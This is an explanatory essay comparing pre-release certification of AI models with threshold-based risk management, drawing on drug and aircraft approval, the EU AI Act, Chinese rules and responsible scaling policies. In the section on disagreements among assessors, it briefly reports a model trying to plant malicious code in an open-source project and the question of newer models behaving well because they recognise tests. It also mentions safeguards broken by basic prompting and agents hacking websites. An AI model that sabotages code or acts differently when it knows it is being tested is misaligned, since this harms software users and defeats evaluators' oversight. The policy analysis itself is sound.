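# Certifying AI Models as Safe or Managing Their Identified Risks: Two Approaches to Regulating Dangerous Capabilities

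## What certifying a model and managing its risks each mean

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan or test. Governments that fear these models could contribute to severe harm can regulate them in two broad ways. Under *approval regulation*, a company may not release a model until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe enough and issues a certificate. Drug and aircraft law work roughly this way. Under a *threshold approach*, a company may release models by default but must adopt specified constraints once a model reaches a specified level of danger. The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies whose general-purpose systems match or exceed the most advanced ones in capability (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024).

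A developer may not know everything its own model can do, because the model's abilities emerge from training and are not programmed one by one. The developer trains the model on a vast body of text and code, usually by having it predict the next word or part of a word, and the model picks up a wide range of skills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points to skills such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi that improved quite suddenly as models grew, though it notes that other researchers dispute how sudden the jumps were. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. For example, simply asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers significantly.

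A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, building other AI systems, a model's awareness of its own situation (including whether it is being tested), and self-proliferation, which is the ability to break out of its environment and pay for its own computing. The paper is concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

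Testers find out whether a model has such a capability by running an *evaluation*, a structured test of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government testing body, described four kinds in its *approach to evaluations*. Automated question sets are broad but shallow. In red-teaming, experts interact with a model to draw out its capabilities and try to break its protections. Human uplift studies compare what people achieve using the model with what they achieve using existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, the model works semi-independently, using a browser or other software. All of these rely on proxies for the catastrophe itself. Nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, so testers might check whether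 the model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen.

If the results are worrying, the developer can add *safeguards*, which lower the risk without removing the capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send, and checking who the customers are. The risk that remains is called the *residual risk*.

### Capability, tendency and risk

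A model may be able to write working attack code but still refuse nearly every request for it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore divide evaluations into two sets, one for what a model can do and one for its propensity to use those abilities harmfully. The risk also depends on who can reach the model, which tools it has, and what those people could do without it. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

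The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act also distinguishes between these things. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires companies to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and its affordances, roughly what its surroundings allow it to do, as well as its capabilities.

Some researchers think the field focuses too much on capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that *dangerous capability* is a muddled term, because most capabilities can do harm in some application and many "dangerous" ones can do good, and that testers should instead identify the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour. A healthcare system can also harm people by performing poorly, which a search for dangerous capabilities would not reveal. Shevlane and colleagues leave such failures to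 existing tests. For other risks, they propose the blunt rule that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the safeguards. In the UK institute's early tests, users broke a model's protections immediately with basic prompting, and in those conditions capability was a fair proxy for risk. Capability is a much poorer proxy when only a few vetted laboratories can access the model.

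### Two kinds of claim

A regulator who certifies a model makes a universal claim. Let S be the scope of the certificate, meaning the users, uses, settings and period that it covers, and let H(x) mean that the model does unacceptable harm in situation x. The claim is then

∀x ∈ S: ¬H(x)

or, in words, that in every situation within the scope, no unacceptable harm arises. Someone who reports a danger makes an existential claim. Let C(e) mean that the model displays a specified capability when a person uses it in manner e, with a certain prompt, tool or piece of extra training. The claim is

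∃e: C(e)

that is, at least one such manner of use exists. A single demonstration establishes this. No run of uneventful tests establishes the universal claim, because the next situation may be the exception.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. When a model fails a test, better prompting, extra training or better supporting software might have let it succeed. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type on a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model a better software framework, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

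One claim is about harm and the other is about ability, so they are not exact opposites. A model can have capability C and still deserve its certificate if safeguards keep everyone within S from using that capability. A regulator need not demand mathematical proof, since certification in practice is a judgement that the evidence is strong enough. A developer can also make the claim easier to support by shrinking S.

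Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is also harder than it looks. A demonstration establishes only that the model succeeded on a test, and the test is usually a proxy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. The first claim conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart's view that failure is weak evidence of anything. Both can be right about different tests. Failure is good evidence that a model lacks the capability if the test is much easier than the real task and the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, but weak evidence if either condition is not met.

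A threshold approach can use three kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do. A *risk threshold* is based on the likelihood and severity of harm that a society will accept.

### Four questions to ask of any regime

Laws and proposals mix the two approaches freely, and readers can learn little from labels such as "licensing" or "risk management". They can learn more by asking what someone must show, who must show it, what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and what reopens the decision.

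In their pure forms, certification requires showing the absence of unacceptable harm across a given scope, while risk management requires showing the presence of a named danger. Who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from who runs the tests, since a company's own staff could run every test under either system. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove models dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, whom *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts with Righetti, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk sectors, and ideally to show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. They concede that no developer can do this at present.

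The two systems differ most in practice when the evidence is inconclusive. Approval regulation then keeps the model off the market, while a threshold approach allows its release. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a middle course for cases where testers have found no severe risk but notable uncertainty remains. The developer would release the model, keep its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) away from high-risk parties, and watch closely for new techniques that make it more dangerous. If, say, twelve months pass without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the unrestricted class.

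Any sensible regime needs to specify what reopens a decision, because models can become much more capable after release. Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating a light version of the assessment every three months or so, and again before each large update. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds outside events, such as the discovery of a new way to get round safeguards. These proposals assume that the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once it has published the weights.

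### One model and one ambiguous test

A hypothetical general assistant, Alder, is good at digesting scientific papers. Its developer runs an uplift study in which eighty people with no training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory-planning task that stands in for one step towards a weapon. Forty have Alder and forty have only web search. Fourteen people in the Alder group succeed (35%), compared with nine in the other group (22.5%). The gain is 12.5 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +32. If the law set its limit at a gain of 25 points, this result would be consistent both with Alder giving no help and with Alder exceeding the limit.

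Under approval regulation, the developer has to show that the gain is below 25 points. The study does not show this, so Alder stays unreleased. The developer can run a bigger study, since with about a hundred people in each group and the same success rates, the top of the interval would fall just under 25. It can also ask for a narrower certificate that covers, for example, only vetted hospitals. Besides biology, the application has to address cyberattacks, manipulation and everything else within the scope. In the meantime, the developer and the people who would have used Alder bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

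Under a threshold approach, someone has to show that the gain reaches 25 points, and the same study does not show that either. The company therefore releases Alder with no special safeguards for biology. If a university team later gets a gain of 30 points from the model, the constraints apply from then on. Until that happens, the public bears the risk created by the uncertainty.

If the rule instead counted the line as crossed unless the developer could rule that out, the constraints would apply to Alder at once, because its interval reaches 32. They might include a filter on biology requests and tighter security around the weights. To remove them, the developer would have to show that nobody within the scope could get 25 points of help from Alder. This is again a universal claim, so for this one danger the developer would face nearly the same burden as under approval regulation. According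 to *Safety Cases* (2024), an argument that a model is simply unable to do harm needs a large margin, because later improvements may strengthen the model after release. That argument is easy to make for GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, but not for Alder. Safety buffers also impose constraints before anyone has shown that the danger exists, because developers who use them set the alarm at a score that a model should reach some months, or some amount of computing, before the danger itself.

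The rule still differs from certification in two ways. Alder can go on sale if its safeguards are good enough, and the developer doesn't have to prove anything about dangers the law does not name. If no available safeguard satisfies the law, the first difference disappears, and the rule, whatever it is called, bans the model until the developer proves it safe.

The European code already includes something like certification. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* accept that they will often need to use state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. They also commit to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market. The company makes that decision itself, without a certificate from a regulator, but the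 model is not presumed safe at the outset.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing came to wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. *Frontier AI Regulation* followed that summer, with contributors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards. One possible way was to require a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other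 approaches looked inadequate, and feared that requiring them for the models that existed then would be an excessive burden.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included a licensing regime for sophisticated general-purpose models. According to the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, a licence would depend on whether the developer maintained programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Meeting these conditions would not prove that a given model was safe, so by the first of the four questions this was a check on the company's procedures and only loosely a form of certification. In *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), which drew on workshops held that summer, Toner and Fist judged even this too early. They wrote that it would be premature to make tests mandatory by law when there was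 no agreed set of them, and recommended starting with a registry of large models.

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate AI models, but not to certify them as safe. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the goal of the evaluations "will not be to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and that the institute will not be responsible for release decisions. It warns that tests might miss the limits of a model's capabilities and might fail to give assurance that safeguards work. The government did expect the tests to lead to better-informed decisions and give early warning of the most concerning risks. In February 2024, the institute repeated that it would not designate systems as safe, and added that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments" of a system's safety.

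The AI Security Institute's decision not to certify models as safe may partly reflect its role, since it is not a regulator and has no power over releases. Its later *Early lessons* adds that the institute considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

Hawley and Blumenthal moved closer to certification two years after their framework. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced model in interstate or foreign commerce until the model met the bill's safety criteria. This would shift the condition from the company's procedures to the model itself.

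## The case for requiring a safety certificate before release

The argument for approval regulation starts from harms that nobody can undo. Recalling a faulty car works well because most of the damage has yet to happen when the fault appears. Recalling an AI model would achieve little after it had helped someone start a pandemic, and a developer cannot recall a model at all once it has published the weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually waited for a catastrophe before adapting. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting may be fatal with AI that surpasses human intelligence, because a society might not recover from the first disaster.

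A rough calculation shows when a delay for testing pays for itself. Suppose that a model has probability p of causing a loss L if its developer releases it today, that testing would catch and avert the danger with probability d, and that each month of delay costs society B. Then m months of testing are worthwhile if

p × d × L > m × B

If the possible loss (L) is $200 billion, tests catch half of all dangers (d = 0.5), and a three-month delay costs $1 billion a month, testing is worthwhile when the probability of the loss (p) is above 3%. If the possible loss is $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.3%. Irreversible harm makes L larger because nobody can cut it short. The result depends just as much on d, because a certificate requirement only delays release if its tests catch nothing.

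Advocates also argue that the developer should carry the burden of proof. The developer holds the weights, the training data and the results of its own tests, and it decides how hard to look for problems. It profits from release, while other people bear much of any harm. A regulator that has to prove a model is dangerous must get the evidence from the company that stands to lose by supplying it. Requiring the developer to prove safety means that missing evidence counts against release.

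Requiring a certificate before release changes how much evidence about safety companies produce. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that companies test more under approval regulation because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than they would set themselves. Companies also follow the regulator's methods more closely, since results from other methods may not count. A company with more products on the way has another reason to behave well, because a good reputation can speed up later approvals. And when every competitor must meet the same requirement, a company that wants to test for longer is less likely to lose its market to one that skips the tests.

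### How the FDA approves a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a stated use, known as its indication. The company first tests the molecule in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to begin human trials, and may start them if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Phase I trials typically involve 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, and are used to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase II trials enrol up to several hundred patients and provide the first substantial evidence of whether the drug works. Phase III trials usually enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

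The company sends the results to the FDA in a large dossier, together with manufacturing data and a proposed label. Reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks for the patients who would take the drug, so they will accept side effects from a cancer treatment that they would not accept from a headache pill. After approval, the FDA can require further trials, collect reports of harm, change the label or take the drug off the market. However, Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

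An approval asserts that the drug works for its indication and that its benefits outweigh its known risks. This is much narrower than a claim that the drug will harm nobody. It leaves rare side effects open, for a reason that simple statistics makes clear. If none of n patients suffers a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as p, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

at 95% confidence. A trial in which 3,000 people take the drug without incident therefore cannot exclude a side effect that strikes one person in a thousand. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The approval also says little about other uses, although American doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for conditions that its label does not mention.

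### How the FAA certifies an aircraft type

The FAA's type certificate covers the design of an aircraft and all its parts. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on the *certification basis*, the list of airworthiness standards the design must meet, with special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. They then agree on how to show compliance with each requirement, such as by engineering analysis, a ground test or a flight test. The manufacturer carries out the plan, the FAA or people acting for it check the findings, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. A separate production certificate allows the company to build copies, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

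FAA guidance for large airliners accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is extremely improbable, or about one in a billion flight hours. No company can fly a billion hours before selling an aircraft, so engineers calculate the figure from component failure rates and assumptions about how pilots will respond. A certificate means that the design meets the standards, but those assumptions may still be false, and the standards may not cover everything that could go wrong.

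The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much can depend on such assumptions. The FAA approved it in March 2017 as an amendment to the certificate of the original 737, which dated from the 1960s. The new model's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

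The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of those authorised employees knew about the simulator result, but none reported it to the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful without key FAA officials knowing. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

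Monitoring after approval also failed at first. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. Regulators grounded it only after the second crash. An AI regulator would probably rely on developers' staff at least as heavily as the FAA relied on Boeing's, because few people outside the companies know their models as well.

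### Proposals for certifying AI

Mark and Scher point to Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) as a guide to how FAA certification could be applied to AI. Under Salvador's scheme, a developer that plans to use more than a set amount of training computation must open a certification project before it starts. The regulator grants a training authorisation once the developer has described the model, set out a timetable, estimated how its capabilities will grow and shown that agreed security measures are in place. While the model trains under supervision, the developer and the regulator draw up a certification basis and plan experiments to test each requirement. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the regulator verifies them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that states the conditions of lawful use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe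 after release.

The first gate comes before training, so the scheme also addresses the danger that someone steals a model before its release. Salvador concedes that a complete list of requirements may be hard to write, that tests cannot yet reliably show compliance, and that companies might quietly use uncertified models in-house. He wants better tests and clearer conditions for release before any government adopts the scheme.

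Mark and Scher think US law would allow a scheme of this kind if Congress created it. They consider approval at three points (training, publication of weights, and access through a company's servers) and examine the most likely lawsuits. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it does cover the development or output of models, they expect courts to accept licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which is an advance limit on speech with enough procedural safeguards. The law is unsettled, and their main precedent, *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over export licences for encryption software, never reached the Supreme Court.

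They see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, so existing agencies could not simply start licensing models. Rulemaking might also be too slow for AI. Due process worries them less, although they advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

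Mark and Scher also consider a companion policy of classifying dangerous AI research as the government classifies nuclear secrets. This is much harder to defend, because courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A government can therefore probably require a licence to release a model more easily than it can stop a researcher from publishing the method behind it.

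The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov described it as barring models that did not meet its safety criteria. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, if the Secretary of Energy asked, hand over a system's code, training data, weights and details of its training. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

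The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks it found. The bill does not expressly allow the Secretary to block a model whose report is alarming, so the developer's obligation before release is to cooperate with the tests. Certification might come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the programme's findings. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

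The bill went to the Senate commerce committee. A year later, after AI agents had hacked into public websites, the bill's sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 15 September 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

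Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants certification that changes with the technology. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Developers of the most capable models would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before entering the US market. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which developers would not see in advance. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped to have it running before the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency that could block releases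 from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis described the year's hacking incidents as "early warning shots" (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026) and said that worse could follow within a year or two. He called for an international standards body and a certification process that is proportionate to the risks and can adapt quickly (Aristegui Noticias, *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro*, 2026). Such a certificate would mean that a model had passed the current tests. Updating the tests quarterly would make them less likely to be obsolete, but would also make it hard to compare one model's certificate with the next model's.

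### Certification in European and Chinese law

The EU's AI Act already requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. The provider of such a system must show, before selling it, that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers make this assessment themselves for most of the uses on the Act's list, but some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider follows recognised standards. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing approval procedure. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and appliances. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

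A provider uses the CE mark to declare that a system meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model would need one, while the model itself falls under separate duties. Where providers assess themselves, no regulator examines the evidence before the sale, so Carpenter and Ezell distinguish the European system from approval regulation. There has also been little time to see how well the European system works. The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

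China comes closer to requiring a safety certificate before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review the company's documents and test the model before they accept the filing. The rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

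Chinese regulators also set numerical pass marks, which Western proposals lack. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But most of the 31 risks concern content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A model could meet all these marks and still give expert help with a cyberattack that the questions did not cover. China's experience shows that a government can screen widely used AI services before release, but it offers much less evidence that such screening can detect dangerous capabilities.

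### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. The FDA can say exactly what it is regulating because a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new software, and it is unclear which changes should count as a new product. Regulators can also estimate a drug's risks by combining data from the thousands of patients who take it, but data on AI models is harder to combine because reports about one version may not apply to another.

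Someone can steal or copy an AI model before its release, whereas an unapproved drug in a laboratory threatens hardly anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs or data centres as well as releases. Supervising them would take many more people than governments now employ for this work. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies had over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that no similar workforce oversees AI developers. Regulators might be able to detect large training runs from their use of computing power, but a developer could move to a country with laxer rules.

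Their most serious doubt is about the tests. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, including damage to the liver and heart, and have long-established ways to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list of what can go wrong with AI, let alone the probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to examine the disasters they have already imagined. This objection applies to any certificate whose scope is "general use", though a later section considers whether anyone can show a general-purpose model to be safe despite it.

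One reply is to narrow the scope of approval, as the FDA does when it approves a drug for a specific use. In the essay *Safe, as They See It*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) suggests that approval should cover a particular combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to check would need a different approval from one that sends them itself, even if both used the same model. Connecting a system to a company's live database would mean reconsidering its approval. However, a regulator would have to issue far more certificates under this approach, and they would not stop people who ignore the conditions from misusing published weights.

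### Delay, capture and the missing endpoint

The first danger is delay. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments that precede the decision, which suggests that speeding up the regulator's decision would save less than critics suppose. Advocates reply that regulators can learn to accept evidence that is quicker to gather. The FDA now approves many drugs on *surrogate endpoints*, such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Hassabis's 30-day review would be much shorter than a drug trial, but testers would be unlikely to discover in a month a problem that emerges only after long use.

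The second danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large developers can afford the paperwork more easily than new competitors, and under Hassabis's plan they would provide most of the money and advise on the first tests. His safeguards are a board that includes independent experts, tests that developers cannot see in advance, and an exemption for models below the frontier. Other advocates would compare the assessors' findings with those of government institutes and pay outsiders who find problems the assessors missed. The 737 MAX is a reason to take such checks seriously, because the FAA depended on employees of Boeing, which wanted the certificate.

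Even honest assessors can disagree about what a result means. Brinsa describes a test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. When Anthropic replayed the episode, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and newer models between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that recognising a test explained the newer models' better behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had run the original test, thought it was still unclear whether it did. A certificate would have to rest on one of these readings, and Brinsa objects that Hassabis has not settled who would choose between them.

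Such disagreements stem from the lack of an agreed endpoint, the measured result that decides whether a product passes. A cancer trial can count deaths, but AI developers have no accepted measure of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell call this mismatch perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation, though they do not regard it as permanent. The US drug law of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block new ones. Congress added review before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about a hundred people, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Statistics and clinical trials improved alongside the law. Reporting duties and optional tests for AI might similarly prepare the way for approval, and the Senate bill fits that pattern because it puts tests first and recommended standards afterwards.

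Some advocates argue that governments should require certificates before the science is ready, because companies will invest more in safety evidence once they cannot sell without it. That is plausible where better tests are achievable, but a legal requirement cannot guarantee that anyone will develop them. A gradual approach, however, could be too slow. American drug law took more than half a century to reach its modern form, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI harms could occur while regulators were still learning.

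## The case for constraining only the dangers that are found

Supporters of the threshold approach agree that nobody can yet measure the overall safety of a general-purpose model. They therefore propose to base regulation only on narrower questions that testers can answer by experiment, such as whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task or can break into a well-defended network.

The threshold approach also leaves most models unconstrained. Suppose developers release 50 models each year, two of which could give real help with a weapon. If tests catch nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flag one in ten harmless ones, regulators will constrain between six and seven models a year on average and let more than 40 through without delay. A regulator that issues certificates would delay all 50, and with the same tests it would miss the same dangerous models unless it also blocked those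 with unclear results. Under the threshold approach, developers would release one dangerous model without constraints every five years on average, or one every year if the tests caught only half of the dangerous models.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to constrain only the dangers that tests find. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. It hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the first group is right, the tests will soon find dangers and the constraints will apply, while if the second group is right, developers will have to do little beyond running the tests.

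Regulators and companies can also start before the science is mature. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it. Drug law took decades to mature, and he doubted that a slower, more careful process would reduce the risks from AI quickly enough.

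### How a conditional commitment works

Karnofsky calls these rules if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through the example of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser, anyone with access to it would have the expertise.

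The developer then identifies the capability that this route requires, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In this case, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person, through back-and-forth conversation, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Rough figures make the threshold easier to test. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published later that year, proposes six capabilities that might deserve such preparation.

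Developers then design tests. They cannot ask anyone to build a real weapon, but they can set tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model by answering novices' questions over chat. This shows which steps novices fail at and whether expert advice gets them through, so it also tests whether the feared route to harm is real, though it doesn't measure what any existing model can do. Researchers can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests, for instance by asking a model to diagnose a problem from a photograph of a participant's work.

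The easiest tests to run use a task that is less difficult than the dangerous one, such as answering biology questions. Karnofsky notes that most evaluations at the time were like this. They can help rule out a danger, but a model that does well may only have memorised similar questions, so the developer needs harder tests before concluding that it has reached the tripwire.

Developers test models at intervals, so the tests have to give warning before a model reaches the danger threshold. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and at least every three months. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model still needed six times its effective compute to reach the threshold. After a model passed, its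 effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

This arithmetic depends on predicting how a model's abilities will grow with computation. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. The policy's next version kept the principle of a margin but dropped the figure, which left outsiders no number to check.

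If a model comes close to the tripwire, the developer has to apply safeguards against the particular way the model could cause harm. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. The developer has to meet both conditions because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A red team would judge the first condition met only after trying and failing to get around the safeguards.

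A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development as soon as the warning signs appeared. According to METR, some capabilities might call for an indefinite pause. If a model could cause human extinction, for example, adequate protection might depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict.

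### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR said a good policy should state its limits, protections, evaluations and responses, and explain how outsiders could hold the company to them. It did not offer these policies as a substitute for regulation. METR credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who made the same point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He believed good policies could dramatically reduce risk but did not expect every developer to adopt them voluntarily.

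These commitments were also meant to change how companies behaved in the meantime. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in February 2026, that one of his goals had been to create "forcing functions". A company that has said it cannot safely train a model without certain protections has a reason to build them in time. Some evidence suggests that this worked. Karnofsky's 2024 article quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to expand their hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards.

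OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish similar documents. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu among the signatories. All 16 companies promised to say when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below that level.

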